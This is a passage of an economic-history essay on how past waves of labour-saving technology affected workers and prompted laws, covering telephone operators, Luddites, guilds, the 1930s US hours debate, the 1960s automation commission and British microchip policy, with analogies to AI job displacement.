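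After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a town dropped immediately and permanently by 50 to 80%. But the young women who entered the job market afterwards were just as likely to be working as those before them. The share with jobs changed by an estimated 0.03 of a percentage point, on a base of about 40%. They were also no more likely to be married or in school.

That estimate is less precise than it looks. The lost switchboard jobs equaled only 0.66% of all young women, and the margin of error is so wide that Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall of that size only at just above the 10% significance level. The result is convincing because they can see where the women went. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists or secretaries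 rose by 0.5. Typists earned about as much as operators and waitresses earned less, so the new jobs paid slightly less on average.

Unlike cheap yarn, which had created work for weavers, the dial did not create these jobs directly. It saved little money at first and needed only a few technicians, mostly men. Most of the new secretarial work appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross infer that firms found uses for capable young women once the telephone company stopped hiring them. This adjustment seems to have worked less well in factory towns and in places hit hard by the Depression.

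It was different for the women who were already telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 of them between censuses ten years apart. Women are hard to follow across censuses because most changed their names when they married, so they used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They compared each operator with similar working women from her own neighbourhood, and with operators in towns that had kept manual switchboards.

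Ten years later, operators whose town had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Hardly any of them had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in hotels and offices. Women who had been 26 or older were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, in a group where a little over half would have been working anyway. Those who still worked were 11 points more likely to have changed occupations, their occupations paid roughly 5% less, and some had left town.

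The census is taken every ten years, so it misses what happened to workers in between. Feigenbaum and Gross fill part of this gap with a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, published in 1933 by the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 are not accounted for.

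Most of these women were not ruined. Many would soon have left work to marry even without the dial, and the youngest lost little. The dial hurt those who had made a career of the job. The weavers fared much worse, partly because their circumstances were different. Office work was growing around the operators, and a cutover took two or three years to prepare. The weavers were competing with an ever cheaper product at the end of a long war, and they went on doing so for decades.

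### How far two trades can carry the argument

Both cases were more or less bound to show harm. People remember the handloom weavers because they were ruined. Feigenbaum and Gross chose operators because a single company abolished most of the job on a known date, which is an unusual way for work to disappear. Most of the labour-saving changes that Jerome collected were small, and a firm can often cut a few jobs by not replacing workers who leave. To learn how often mechanisation ruins a trade, one would need a list of mechanised trades compiled by someone who didn't know how each had turned out.

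The American surveys of displaced workers in the 1920s, which covered several industries, also support this view. Hand spinning may be another example. Acemoglu and Johnson count spinning as the painless case, partly because workers rioted against the machines in 1779 and then stopped. But they write mostly about the weavers who gained, and much less about the spinners. Spinning was paid work for women all over rural England, much of it in wool, and a woman in Suffolk could not easily take up a loom in Lancashire. We can learn very little about how these women fared from the fact that they didn't riot.

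None of this contradicts the claim that machines made later generations richer. An operator could lose her job at thirty-five and see her daughter become a secretary. The gains took longer in some cases than in others. They reached the operators' successors after a few years. Cotton factories hired the weavers' children, and employed 331,000 people by 1850, but real pay in them had barely risen in thirty years, so the weavers' grandchildren were more likely to benefit than their children. A parent may accept a loss for a child's sake, but it is harder to ask someone to accept one for a grandchild not yet born.

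Acemoglu and Johnson go further and argue that the harm was a matter of choice, because employers could have used machines in other ways and a stronger workforce could have made them share the proceeds. Neither handloom weaving nor telephone operating is a good test of this argument. A union of handloom weavers would have had to organise 240,000 people scattered over thousands of cottages, in a trade anyone could join. Telephone operators had unions in some towns before 1920, and those towns were about 9 percentage points more likely to have switched to dial telephones by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross give this finding little weight because company unions had replaced the independent ones by the early 1920s. But it is consistent with Ricardo's view that employers often had no use for a machine until wages rose.

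## The view that resistance rarely stops a machine

Even workers who were right about what a machine would do to them have seldom managed to keep it out. Transformer argues that this is because the few people who lose their living complain loudly, while the many who benefit stay quiet and gain enough to ignore the complaints. It expects the same to happen with AI. Law students will object if there are fewer openings for junior lawyers, but most people will enjoy lower legal fees.

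The argument is at least as old as the Luddites. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reprints an 1812 Manchester handbill in which a writer signing himself "An Old Weaver" asked colliers, canal diggers and carpenters how machinery had injured them. "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" he asked, comparing the rioters to Thames ferrymen who had rioted over a new bridge. He said weavers had benefited too, because their small children could now earn a living.

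People who gain from a machine help it spread by buying the cheaper stockings or the cheaper book, without having to campaign for it. The old trade then loses its customers, and its members can prevent that only if somebody with authority stops the sale.

### Printing in Venice

Filippo de Strata asked the Doge to ban the printing press in 1473 or 1474, but by then the Venetian government had already sided with the printers. In 1469 the city's councillors gave Johannes of Speyer, a German immigrant, the sole right to print there for five years, as they often did for foreigners who brought a new craft (Kostylo 2008, *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's Venetian monopoly (1469)*). He died within months, the councillors let the monopoly lapse, and anyone could then open a press.

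Readers gained a great deal from printing. By Kostylo's figures, a printed book cost a quarter or a fifth as much to produce as a hand-copied one. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* counts 176 Venetian editions by about the time de Strata wrote, 593 by 1480 and more than 4,000 by 1500.

De Strata was right to worry as a scribe. History of Information counts 1,035 dated manuscripts from 1466–70, 800 from 1471–75, and only 309 from 1486–90. Some scribes kept working because rich collectors still preferred manuscripts and moving into printing was risky. Only 23 of the hundred or so printing houses that had operated in Venice by 1490 were active in the following decade. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer, then went back to copying when his press failed.

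### The Luddites, region by region

The Luddite attacks took place during an economic slump. Randall (2006) describes in *Engines of Mischief* how the economic war with Napoleon and then a quarrel with the United States had shut British cloth out of its main markets. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were also poor, so food was expensive just as work ran short.

In Nottinghamshire, knitters worked at home on rented frames for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. Some hosiers had begun using wide frames to make flat cloth that could be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. This took less skill, so women and apprentices could do it for lower pay. Nobody had objected to wide frames while they made pantaloons. On 11 March 1811, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd in the village of Arnold broke fifty frames. By the end of the year, hosiers were getting letters signed "Ned Ludd"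 that demanded full prices and properly made stockings. *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, reproduces a declaration in which the knitters called an Act of Parliament void, said their old royal charter was still in force, and promised to destroy every frame that made "spurious articles".

Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted to get rid of the shearing frame because it could eliminate their trade. By early April 1812, most of the small workshops that had bought frames had either dismantled them or had them smashed by Luddites. The big mills were harder to attack. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds with flagstones and soldiers, and when a large band of Luddites tried to storm it on 12 April, the defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month, gunmen murdered another mill owner, William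 Horsfall.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, rioters attacked power looms, though food riots and radical politics were mixed in with the attacks. Crowds gathered in daylight, sometimes in the thousands. Gunfire from the Daniel Burton and Sons mill at Middleton fatally wounded five people, but the firm then announced that it would stop using its looms. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that housed some 170 steam looms.

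The government responded with the death penalty and troops. In February 1812 the Home Secretary introduced a bill to hang anyone who broke a stocking frame or lace frame, an offence that already carried up to fourteen years' transportation. Lord Byron attacked the bill in his first speech to the Lords, but both houses passed it by large majorities and it was law by early March. George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, who opposed the Luddites, had warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. Randall thinks the Act was useless for prosecuting people but that the fear of hanging, together with more troops, quietened the Midlands.

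Estimates of troop numbers differ mainly in whom they include. Transformer gives about 12,000 soldiers and EBSCO about 13,000. Both are close to the total of the three commands Randall lists, which had 7,000 men around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. Including the local militia, there may have been 35,000. Historians generally date the end of the threat to the mass hangings of January 1813, although isolated attacks continued for some years. EBSCO also attributes the end partly to better economic conditions.

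In Yorkshire the small masters did not put their shearing frames back that spring, but the fortified mills kept theirs running and could undersell anyone who finished cloth by hand. The croppers' success in the small workshops therefore did not save their trade. The power loom recovered even faster, and Britain had several times as many in 1820 as in 1813.

### How few were the losers?

Transformer estimates that there were at most a few thousand active Luddites, well under 1% of the textile workforce, which numbered as many as a million. It suggests this helps explain why the government could contain them. The estimate seems reasonable for the men who went out at night with hammers, since most bands had fewer than a dozen members.

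It is a poor measure of how many people supported them. Coldham complained that he could hardly find a knitter "who is not heart and soul embarked in it". The knitters' peaceful petition to Parliament gathered more than 10,000 signatures within days. Of the seven people Randall lists as killed in the fighting at Middleton, only two were cotton workers; the others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

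It is also not clear that most people had benefited by 1812. Cloth was cheap, but bread was expensive, and ordinary wages barely rose for decades. The Luddites lost to a Parliament that few working men could vote for, and to the army it funded. Transformer's mechanism may explain why later generations didn't want to undo the result, but it explains much less about how the government won.

### Machines or wages?

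Historians have argued for a century about what the Luddites wanted. Some call the attacks collective bargaining by riot, a way of putting pressure on employers that English workers had used for generations. Thompson thought the movement was always close to revolution. More recently, Brian Merchant argued in *Blood in the Machine*, as Brookings paraphrases it, that they fought "the enclosure of their future" and not technology.

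The Nottinghamshire evidence mostly supports the bargaining view. At one hosier's house the attackers smashed every wide frame and left the ordinary frames alone, though they also broke the furniture. In a letter of February 1812, now in the National Archives, a magistrate wrote that up to a fifth of the knitters in many places had been out of work, that some hosiers had used this to cut the rates they paid, and that resentment of those hosiers was the "leading feature" of the attacks. When one frame-breaker took some cloth, somebody returned it the next day.

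But the magistrate also admitted that he could find no motive for some attacks. According to the reward poster for the five frames broken at Lenton, all of them were working at the full price, and the men who worked them signed a statement that they had no complaint. An employer put up most of the reward, so the poster is not a neutral source. Still, it suggests that the Luddites didn't always choose their targets as carefully as their modern admirers think.

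Merchant's reading fits Yorkshire and Lancashire less well. A cropper who told an owner to pull down his shearing frames within a week wanted the machines gone, not better terms. The croppers had reason to give up on negotiation, because they had spent years asking Parliament to enforce the old laws that protected their trade, and in 1809 Parliament repealed those laws.

### Where resistance worked

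The Luddites may be the wrong case to generalise from. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2023), in *Managing the AI Backlash*, thinks the medieval craft guilds are a better analogy for AI. A guild was an association of masters with a legal right to decide who could practise a trade in a town, and often how. In fifteenth-century Cologne, for example, the linen-twisters' guild banned horse-powered twisting wheels.

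Guilds could do this because rulers backed them. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) describes guilds lobbying against new devices, forbidding members to use new processes and boycotting goods from places that used them. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer reasoned that if one shoemaker with new tools made 70 shoes a day where others made 20, he would ruin a hundred or more of them. In Austria, Bavaria, Württemberg and Silesia, guilds used government protection to keep out new techniques well into the nineteenth century.

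Ogilvie starts from nearly the same facts as Transformer but reaches the opposite conclusion. Guild masters organised because they were few and each had a lot to lose, while their many customers each lost too little from high prices to do the same. As long as a prince made the decision, being outnumbered did not put the masters at a disadvantage, and they could offer him benefits such as loans, gifts and help collecting taxes.

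The bans had limits. Entrepreneurs in the Rhineland got round the guilds by obtaining factory permits from a neighbouring state, and in England the new machinery appeared in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham. Guild masters also invented some techniques. Ogilvie compares places with strong and weak guilds and judges that guilds reduced innovation overall. Those places differed in other ways too, but the pattern appears in many countries and industries.

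Campanella goes too far when he claims that scribes' guilds kept printing from wide use until the eighteenth century. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) cites an estimate of more than 20 million books printed before 1501. Joel Mokyr, in a passage on the blog Wiser Today (2011), makes the more modest claim that the scribes of Paris delayed printing there by twenty years. Even that looks too long, since Paris got its first press in 1470, only a year after Venice, and printing had hardly spread beyond Gutenberg's home town of Mainz before the mid-1460s.

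### Who has the ear of the government

Rulers had once protected the guilds, but VoxEU's *Unleashing growth*, by the economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente, notes that governments in Britain and elsewhere began ruling against them about fifty years before the Luddites. Desmet and Parente think growing markets caused the change. In a small market, a new machine isn't profitable, so nobody needs a guild to stop it. In a medium-sized market, it is profitable, but not enough to cover the cost of overcoming the workers' resistance. In a large market, the profits are big enough to defeat the guild or win over the government. Records from 55 Italian cities fit this theory, since guilds were most common in medium-sized cities, although a city's size is only a rough guide to the size of its market. Ogilvie puts more weight on rulers learning to tax and borrow more broadly, so that they no longer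 needed the guilds' money.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that the people who block a machine are those who have power and fear the machine will make them lose it. People who lose money but have no power can't block it, and people who have power and expect to keep it don't want to, because they can tax the new industry.

In their model, a monopolist who controls the state has a rival with better technology. He keeps power with probability q if he blocks the rival and s if he doesn't. Let T be what he can tax from citizens while in power, P his profit from the old technology, R the tax he could raise from the rival, and C the cost of blocking. He blocks when

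(q − s)T + P − sR > C.

Suppose T is 100, P is 10, R is 20 and C is 5. If his power is safe either way, q and s are both 1. The left side is then −10, so he allows the machine. If he has a 90% chance of keeping power when he blocks the machine but only a 50% chance when he allows it, the left side is 40, so he blocks it.

Their historical example is the railway. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, but the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia 501. Landowners in Britain and Germany expected to stay in power, while the rulers of Russia and Austria feared that railways would bring revolution. Russia changed course only after losing the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and Russia's poverty and long distances would have slowed railway building anyway.

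The guilds don't quite fit the rule, because the masters were mostly protecting their incomes. Perhaps they blocked machines because a guild could not tax a factory in the next state, so a ban was the only compensation they could get. But the guilds and the railways suggest that a threatened group needs power, or an ally who has it. The Luddites had neither, and the Swing rioters twenty years later didn't either. Transformer concedes that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have far more influence, which weakens its own forecast. Opponents have also held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops in some countries, though they were more concerned about danger than jobs.

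### Stopping a machine and setting its terms

Transformer claims that hardly any group of workers has entirely blocked a technology in the long run. This is probably true, but a long delay can be enough for the workers affected. A 45-year-old cropper needed hand finishing to last only about fifteen more years, and a guild that kept a machine out for a generation had done enough for its living members.

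Many Nottinghamshire knitters wanted better terms, and for a while they got some. In March 1811 the hosiers publicly recommended the old prices for properly made stockings, and the recommendation seems to have held through the summer. In November some silk hosiers raised their rates by sixpence a pair. But nothing bound the hosiers who had not agreed, and they could undersell those who had.

So the knitters asked Parliament for a law that would bind everyone. A committee examined their case, and for a time the knitters hoped to succeed. In July 1812 the Lords rejected what was left of the bill, and Lord Sidmouth, by then Home Secretary, said he hoped nobody would try to introduce such a principle again.

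People the government wanted to please won concessions more easily. Printers in Venice complained that rivals were ruining them by copying their books. From the 1490s the authorities regularly granted exclusive rights to print particular titles, at least 254 of them by 1526, but they gave the scribes no such help.

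## The view that alarm matters through the laws it leaves behind

The knitters who asked Parliament for a law in 1812 mostly had no votes, and they got no law. In the twentieth century, workers who feared machines could vote, and governments responded with programmes, agencies and commissions. This suggests that a wave of alarm can also be judged by the laws it leaves behind. Even if the machines arrive anyway and the forecasts prove wrong, politicians can for a few years pass measures that would have failed before, and some of those may still be working long after the alarm has faded.

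### How attention becomes law

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in an article on the environment. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which assumes that a determined government could solve the problem quickly. People later learn what a solution would cost and that many of them profit from the cause of the problem. They lose heart or get bored, another issue takes over, and the old one gets only occasional attention. Downs expected this pattern in problems that hurt a minority and come from arrangements that benefit most people. Job losses from labour-saving machines fit that description well. Downs also thought that agencies founded at the height of an alarm usually outlast it and often do some good.

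The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s and published his conclusions in 1984. He thought that the public notices problems, specialists work on proposals (sometimes for many years), and elections change who holds office, all more or less separately. A policy window is a limited period when public attention makes it possible to pass a law that could not have passed before. Someone has to use that period to attach a ready proposal to the problem and find politicians who will vote for it, because there is rarely time to draft a new one.

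If Kingdon is right, a list of the laws passed during an alarm overstates the alarm's effect, because the proposals may predate it and their backers might have got them passed with another argument. Downs's account can also go wrong, because interest in a problem sometimes falls when the problem has gone away.

### The thirty-hour bill

In December 1932 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill to ban from interstate commerce goods produced in any workplace where anyone worked more than six hours a day or five days a week. The American Federation of Labor, the main association of unions, had drafted it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thirty-Hour Week*, Black hoped the bill would create six million jobs. The Senate passed it by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933.

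Fear of machines was one reason people supported a shorter work week. Kidd, in *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, traces the idea partly to economists of the 1920s who thought shorter hours would make up for the jobs that machines took. The Technocracy movement, which made dramatic claims about machines and unemployment in 1932, added to the worry. But Kidd thinks most supporters saw a shorter week as a temporary way to get through the Depression.

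Employers' existing practice suggests the same. *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013) describes how President Hoover began urging industrialists to shorten the week in November 1929, less than a month after the crash. US Steel cut its average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4. In December 1930 it had as many employees as a year earlier, though it was running at 38% of capacity. Across manufacturing, the average week fell from 44.5 hours in June 1930 to 32.8 in June 1932, while the number of workers fell from 7.56 million to 5.10 million. At the June 1930 week, the hours worked in June 1932 would have employed only about 3.8 million people, so sharing the work kept roughly 1.3 million on factory payrolls, assuming it didn't change how much work there was.

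The same arithmetic makes Black's figure of six million jobs look unrealistic. Cutting the average week from 32.8 hours to 30 would have made room for fewer than half a million more factory workers. The true figure would have been higher, because a cap shortens long weeks without lengthening short ones, and the bill covered mines as well as factories. Still, six million was more than the total number of factory workers in June 1932.

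Walter Teagle, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, ran Hoover's work-sharing committee. He compared the shortage of jobs to a famine, in which nobody would feed two-thirds of the people and let the rest starve. His argument for rationing work applies whether or not machines caused the shortage.

President Roosevelt thought the bill too rigid, and his officials hurried to write a replacement. Business groups wanted relief from the antitrust laws so that firms could agree on prices, and unions wanted a guaranteed right to organise. The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June 1933, ten weeks after the Senate vote, gave both groups what they wanted. It is a strong example of Kingdon's argument, because Black had forced the administration to do something and people with older plans supplied most of the law's contents.

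### Limits on machines, 1933–35

Under the new Act, each industry wrote a "code of fair competition" that set wages, hours and often prices, and a new agency, the National Recovery Administration, supervised the codes. Some codes restricted machinery. The cotton mills agreed to run their machines for no more than two forty-hour shifts a week. Steelmakers promised not to start building new blast furnaces or steel furnaces. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* lists alloy casting among the industries with limits on new machinery. Of the 557 main codes, 32 restricted new capacity.

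These limits hardly look like a victory for workers who feared machines. The steel industry justified them by pointing to overcapacity. Half-idle plants were competing for very few orders, and a new furnace would have further hurt the firms that owned the old ones. Employers largely wrote the codes, and they protected themselves from competition much as guild masters had. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) treats the codes as cartels enforced by the government.

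Enforcement did not last. Firms that kept to their code could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and the government asked shoppers to buy only from them. Violators risked a fine of up to $500 a day or six months in prison. Taylor and Klein argue that firms obeyed at first because they overestimated the risk of punishment. By the spring of 1934 they had noticed that the government seldom punished anyone, and hundreds of agreements began to break down. In May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the Act unconstitutional. The limits on machinery had been law for less than two years, and many firms probably ignored them in the second.

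### From thirty hours to forty-four

Black tried again in 1935. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Thirty-Hour Work Week* (1935), a minority report by his opponents on the committee, called the bill contrary to the laws of nature and economics. Nearly all the witnesses it quoted talked about costs. If a firm had to pay for 30 hours what it had paid for 40, each hour of labour would cost a third more, and a small factory with no reserves might close. Neil Carothers, a professor at Lehigh University, reasoned that halving a 44-hour week would destroy the American standard of living and halving it again would end civilisation, so a cut to 30 must do some of the same damage. By that logic, Americans should have become poorer as the week shortened over the previous half-century, but they had not.

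Machines came up mainly in a paper by Victor Clark of the Library of Congress, who thought that people would always want more than machines could make. These extracts are a poor guide to what Black's supporters believed, because opponents chose them. They do suggest that by 1935 the argument in Congress had shifted to wages and prices.

Congress finally passed an hours law in 1938, the Fair Labor Standards Act. It set the week at 44 hours, falling to 40 by 1940, and allowed longer weeks if the employer paid time and a half. The factory week averaged less than 41 hours over the 1930s, according to Neumann and colleagues, and reached only 42.9 even when production surged in the summer of 1933. The average factory therefore already met the 44-hour limit, whereas the cap Congress had started with would have cut hours nearly everywhere.

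Fear of machines did little to bring about the codes or the 1938 law. Meredith Givens, a researcher at the time, estimated that mechanisation explained at most 10 to 15% of joblessness, according to a passage from Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, reprinted by Econlib. Senators had enough reason to vote for shorter hours without any concern about machines.

Fear of machines can more plausibly be credited with Senator Wagner's three bills for displaced workers, which stalled in 1927–29 while the economy boomed. After the crash, Holmes recounts, Hoover signed a measure in July 1930 to count the unemployed better. He vetoed Wagner's bill for employment offices in 1931, but Roosevelt signed a version in June 1933. Wagner's later proposal for unemployment insurance became part of the Social Security Act of 1935. Americans still have official unemployment counts, public employment offices and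 unemployment insurance. Worry about machines helped get the first proposals drafted, but they passed because of the slump.

The American debate faded around 1940. Bix observes that labour-saving machines, which had looked like a threat in the Depression, came to look like an advantage as war approached.

### Automation and the unemployment rate, 1955–66

The next American alarm is a clearer test, because it did not coincide with a great depression and the unemployment rate rose and fell while Congress was acting.

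| Date | What happened | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 1955 | Congressional hearings on automation | about 4.3% |
| May 1961 | President Kennedy asks for a retraining programme | 7.1% |
| March 1962 | Manpower Development and Training Act | 5.6% |
| February 1964 | Large income tax cut | 5.4% |
| August 1964 | Law creating the automation commission | about 5% |
| February 1966 | The commission reports | 3.8% |

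The 1955 hearings led to little. The Joint Economic Committee heard from union leaders and executives and came away fairly optimistic. That same year, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois introduced a bill to help places with chronic unemployment, and President Eisenhower later vetoed two versions of it.

In February 1961, during the recession of 1960–61, 5.4 million people were out of work. That month *Time* magazine published "The Automation Jobless", a story quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, in which a business expert said automation had become the nation's second most important problem, after peace. In May, in the speech that proposed a moon landing, Kennedy also asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers whose skills "automation and industrial change" had made obsolete. Congress passed the training law ten months later.

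Douglas's bill finally became law in 1961 as the Area Redevelopment Act, with $375 million to spend. Ben Seligman, a labour economist, harshly criticised its early results in Commentary in 1964. Douglas had wanted to concentrate on a few of the worst-hit towns to show what could be done, but mayors and governors lobbied to have their own towns included, until the programme covered places that were growing. By the end of 1963 officials had committed more than $200 million, enough for perhaps 20,000 jobs. Much of it went as loans to companies that banks had considered poor risks.

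The training programme was meant to retrain 400,000 people in three years. In 1963 about 65,000 enrolled, 27,500 received training, and 17,000 put it to use. Labor Department officials preferred to say that 88% of those who finished had found jobs, but that figure must have included jobs unrelated to the training. The managers wanted good results, so they set high admission standards and favoured younger applicants. People over 45 made up more than a quarter of the unemployed but only a tenth of the trainees. Older incumbent workers, who had the most to fear from automation, were the least likely to get a place.

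The government's warning system for large layoffs was voluntary. From 1962 the employment service asked employers to give notice, but many were reluctant, partly because the news could hurt their share price. When the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in December 1963, it gave one week's notice to 7,000 people, over 7% of the city's workforce. Congress did not make advance notice compulsory until 1988.

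### The automation commission

By the summer of 1963, people in Washington were discussing a presidential commission on automation. When President Johnson signed the law creating it on 19 August 1964, unemployment had been falling for three years, but there was still plenty of alarm. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press in the middle of the decade, with interest groups demanding action but disagreeing about what kind. A commission was the least demanding measure they could agree on.

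Its fourteen members included the head of the car workers' union, Walter Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson of IBM also took part, but he dissociated himself from any recommendation that involved computers, because his company sold them.

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, argued that machines affected which workers, industries and towns suffered, but that demand mostly determined how many people lost their jobs and for how long. Output per hour of work had risen by about 3% a year since 1947, compared with 2% a year over the previous 35 years, and the Commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9% a year. The economy therefore had to grow by nearly 5% a year to stop unemployment from rising, unless people worked shorter hours. It had grown more slowly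 than that in the late 1950s, and the Commission blamed weak demand for the slow growth and the persistent unemployment that resulted.

The Commission could point to the tax cut of early 1964 as a rough experiment. Unemployment fell afterward from 5.4% to about 4%. Seligman had compared using tax cuts against hard-core unemployment to lighting a match in Antarctica, and he was wrong about the national total. The Vietnam War complicates the comparison, because from mid-1965 it added to demand and took young men out of the job market. But nobody had slowed automation in the meantime, so the fall is strong evidence that automation had not been keeping unemployment up.

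The tax cut therefore did the most to reduce unemployment, though it was not a law about machines and Congress had passed it six months before creating the Commission. An earlier alarm had helped bring it about. Congress, fearing that the Depression would return, had passed the Employment Act of 1946, which set up a Council of Economic Advisers in the White House, and the Council had argued hard for the tax cut.

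The Commission still proposed extensive help for workers displaced by machines. It recommended public jobs for the long-term unemployed, with the government as "employer of last resort". It also wanted a floor under family income, 14 years of free schooling for everyone, a national computer system to match people with vacancies, and a permanent program to help families leave declining areas. The income floor was meant for families who could not provide for themselves, although Holmes describes it as a basic income for all Americans. The Commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which a family below a threshold receives money from the tax office. With a $3,000 floor and benefits reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family earning $2,000 would receive another $2,000.

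Congress enacted none of the three main proposals as proposed. It began paying for public jobs in 1971, after unemployment had climbed back to around 6%. There were roughly 700,000 of these jobs by 1978, but Congress abolished them within a few years. The House twice passed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children, which President Nixon had proposed in 1969, but the Senate never passed it. In 1972 Congress created an income floor for the old, the blind and the disabled and started grants for poorer students, though it never promised anyone 14 years of free schooling. Supporters of these measures argued mostly about poverty and recession, and no longer about automation.

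### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He liked its proposals but objected to the reasoning behind them. He noticed that the commission had carefully avoided the term "technological unemployment," although it had been appointed to deal with that problem.

Leontief asked readers to imagine a commission of horses meeting in 1907. It would have found that the number of horses at work had always grown, that each horse was eating more oats than its parents had, and that working hours were getting shorter. It would have recommended enough public spending to keep demand high. Then the truck and the tractor arrived, and no amount of spending could have kept the horses employed. Output per horse would have risen sharply as the jobs vanished, like output per worker when machines replace people. Leontief added that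 horses that owned shares or land would have done very well.

The fable was aimed at the claim that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The claim had been true so far, but Leontief argued that nothing in economics guarantees it. He thought the real question was how income is divided between workers and the owners of machines, which voters can influence. He believed that a minimum income, if taken seriously, could offset whatever machines did to labour's share. In his account, the Commission found some good answers to the question of how to divide income but avoided the question itself, because its union leaders and executives needed to agree.

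The Commission's diagnosis fit 1966 better than Leontief's, since almost anyone who wanted a job could soon find one. But he was right about a more immediate problem, inflation. He complained that the report ignored what happens when a government keeps demand high and wages and prices start to climb, and by 1969 American prices were rising by more than 5% a year.

By the time the report came out, Washington's attention had moved on. This does not quite fit Downs's cycle, in which the public loses interest after realizing how much solving a problem would require. Americans lost interest in automation because they no longer saw the unemployment that had made them afraid of it.

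### The microchip in Britain

In March 1978 the BBC science series *Horizon* broadcast "Now the Chips Are Down", a documentary about the microprocessor, which put the working parts of a computer on a single silicon chip. The narrator warned that children would grow up without jobs. British unemployment was then about 5.5%. The next year the union leader Clive Jenkins and his colleague Barrie Sherman published *The Collapse of Work*, in which they expected the new technology to destroy millions of jobs over the following decades.

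James Callaghan's Labour government reacted within months by trying to get British industry to adopt the chip faster. Ministers feared that firms that ignored it would lose customers to Japanese and American competitors, and that jobs would disappear too. The £55 million Microprocessor Application Project paid for publicity, training and advice to manufacturers. The state-owned National Enterprise Board backed Inmos, a new company that would make chips in Britain. The government already had the power to subsidise industry, so it did not have to wait for a new law.

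Labour also planned a programme for schools. Margaret Thatcher's government, which was cutting spending almost everywhere else, launched it in 1980 as the Microelectronics Education Programme, to train teachers and produce software. From 1981 the Department of Industry paid half the price of a British-made computer for any secondary school that wanted one, and later did the same for primary schools. In January 1982 the BBC, whose documentary had prompted much of this, began a television course in computing to accompany the BBC Micro, a computer that the Cambridge firm Acorn made for it.

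These programmes soon put at least one computer in nearly every secondary school, though in 1985 there were still about 60 pupils for each computer in secondary schools and more than 100 in primary schools. Acorn sold over a million BBC Micros, when the BBC had expected to sell about 12,000. Many people who later worked in computing say they started on one, but Clive Sinclair's cheap home computers also sold in the millions without a broadcaster's help, so some of those people would presumably have started anyway. The most valuable result, which nobody had planned, was that Acorn's engineers went on to design the ARM processor, whose descendants run nearly all smartphones. Inmos, the company that was supposed to give Britain a chip industry, never became one of the big manufacturers, and the government sold its stake in 1984.

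None of this did much for the people whose jobs were at risk in 1978. Unemployment more than doubled, passing 11% by 1983 and staying there for several years. Most economists blame the recession of 1980–81, high interest rates and a strong pound, which closed factories whether or not they used microprocessors. A twelve-year-old who first used a school computer in 1982 would not look for work until 1986 at the earliest. Typists and machinists had to rely on their unions, which negotiated a couple of hundred "technology agreements" with employers. These mostly covered office staff and dealt with consultation and sometimes job security.

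In Britain, the alarm about chips faded while unemployment was still very high. This is closer to what Downs described than either American case, because people were living with the unemployment they had feared. They had come to blame other causes, chiefly the government's economic policy, and by 1982 ministers were promoting computers with an official Information Technology Year.

### What was quick and what lasted

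Governments moved fastest when they could use existing powers to spend money, or when a measure gave employers something they wanted. Callaghan's ministers needed a few months, and the Recovery Act took ten weeks. Aid for depressed areas took six years and a change of president. Measures to restrain employers did worst. The thirty-hour week never became law, the limits on machinery lapsed with the Recovery Act's codes, and compulsory notice of layoffs came 25 years after the Studebaker closure.

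Employment offices and unemployment insurance lasted, and neither requires anyone to prove that a machine took a job. Programs that require proof of cause are hard to run. In 1962 Congress created special help for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but only if officials could trace the loss to a tariff cut. No group of workers qualified until 1969. A textile worker whose mill had closed might have lost the job because of a new loom, a foreign mill or a bad year, and officials, like economists, would have had trouble telling which.

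Such laws did not require alarm about machines either. Britain opened public labour exchanges in 1910 and passed an unemployment insurance law in 1911 without a machine scare. In the United States, the alarm of the 1920s probably brought such measures forward a little by giving Wagner a reason to have bills ready.

The help also tended not to reach the people who had been afraid. American officials trained young people ahead of those over 45, and British ministers bought computers for children. Teaching the young was cheaper and more popular than compensating middle-aged machinists, and its success was easier to show.

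## How past forecasts scored

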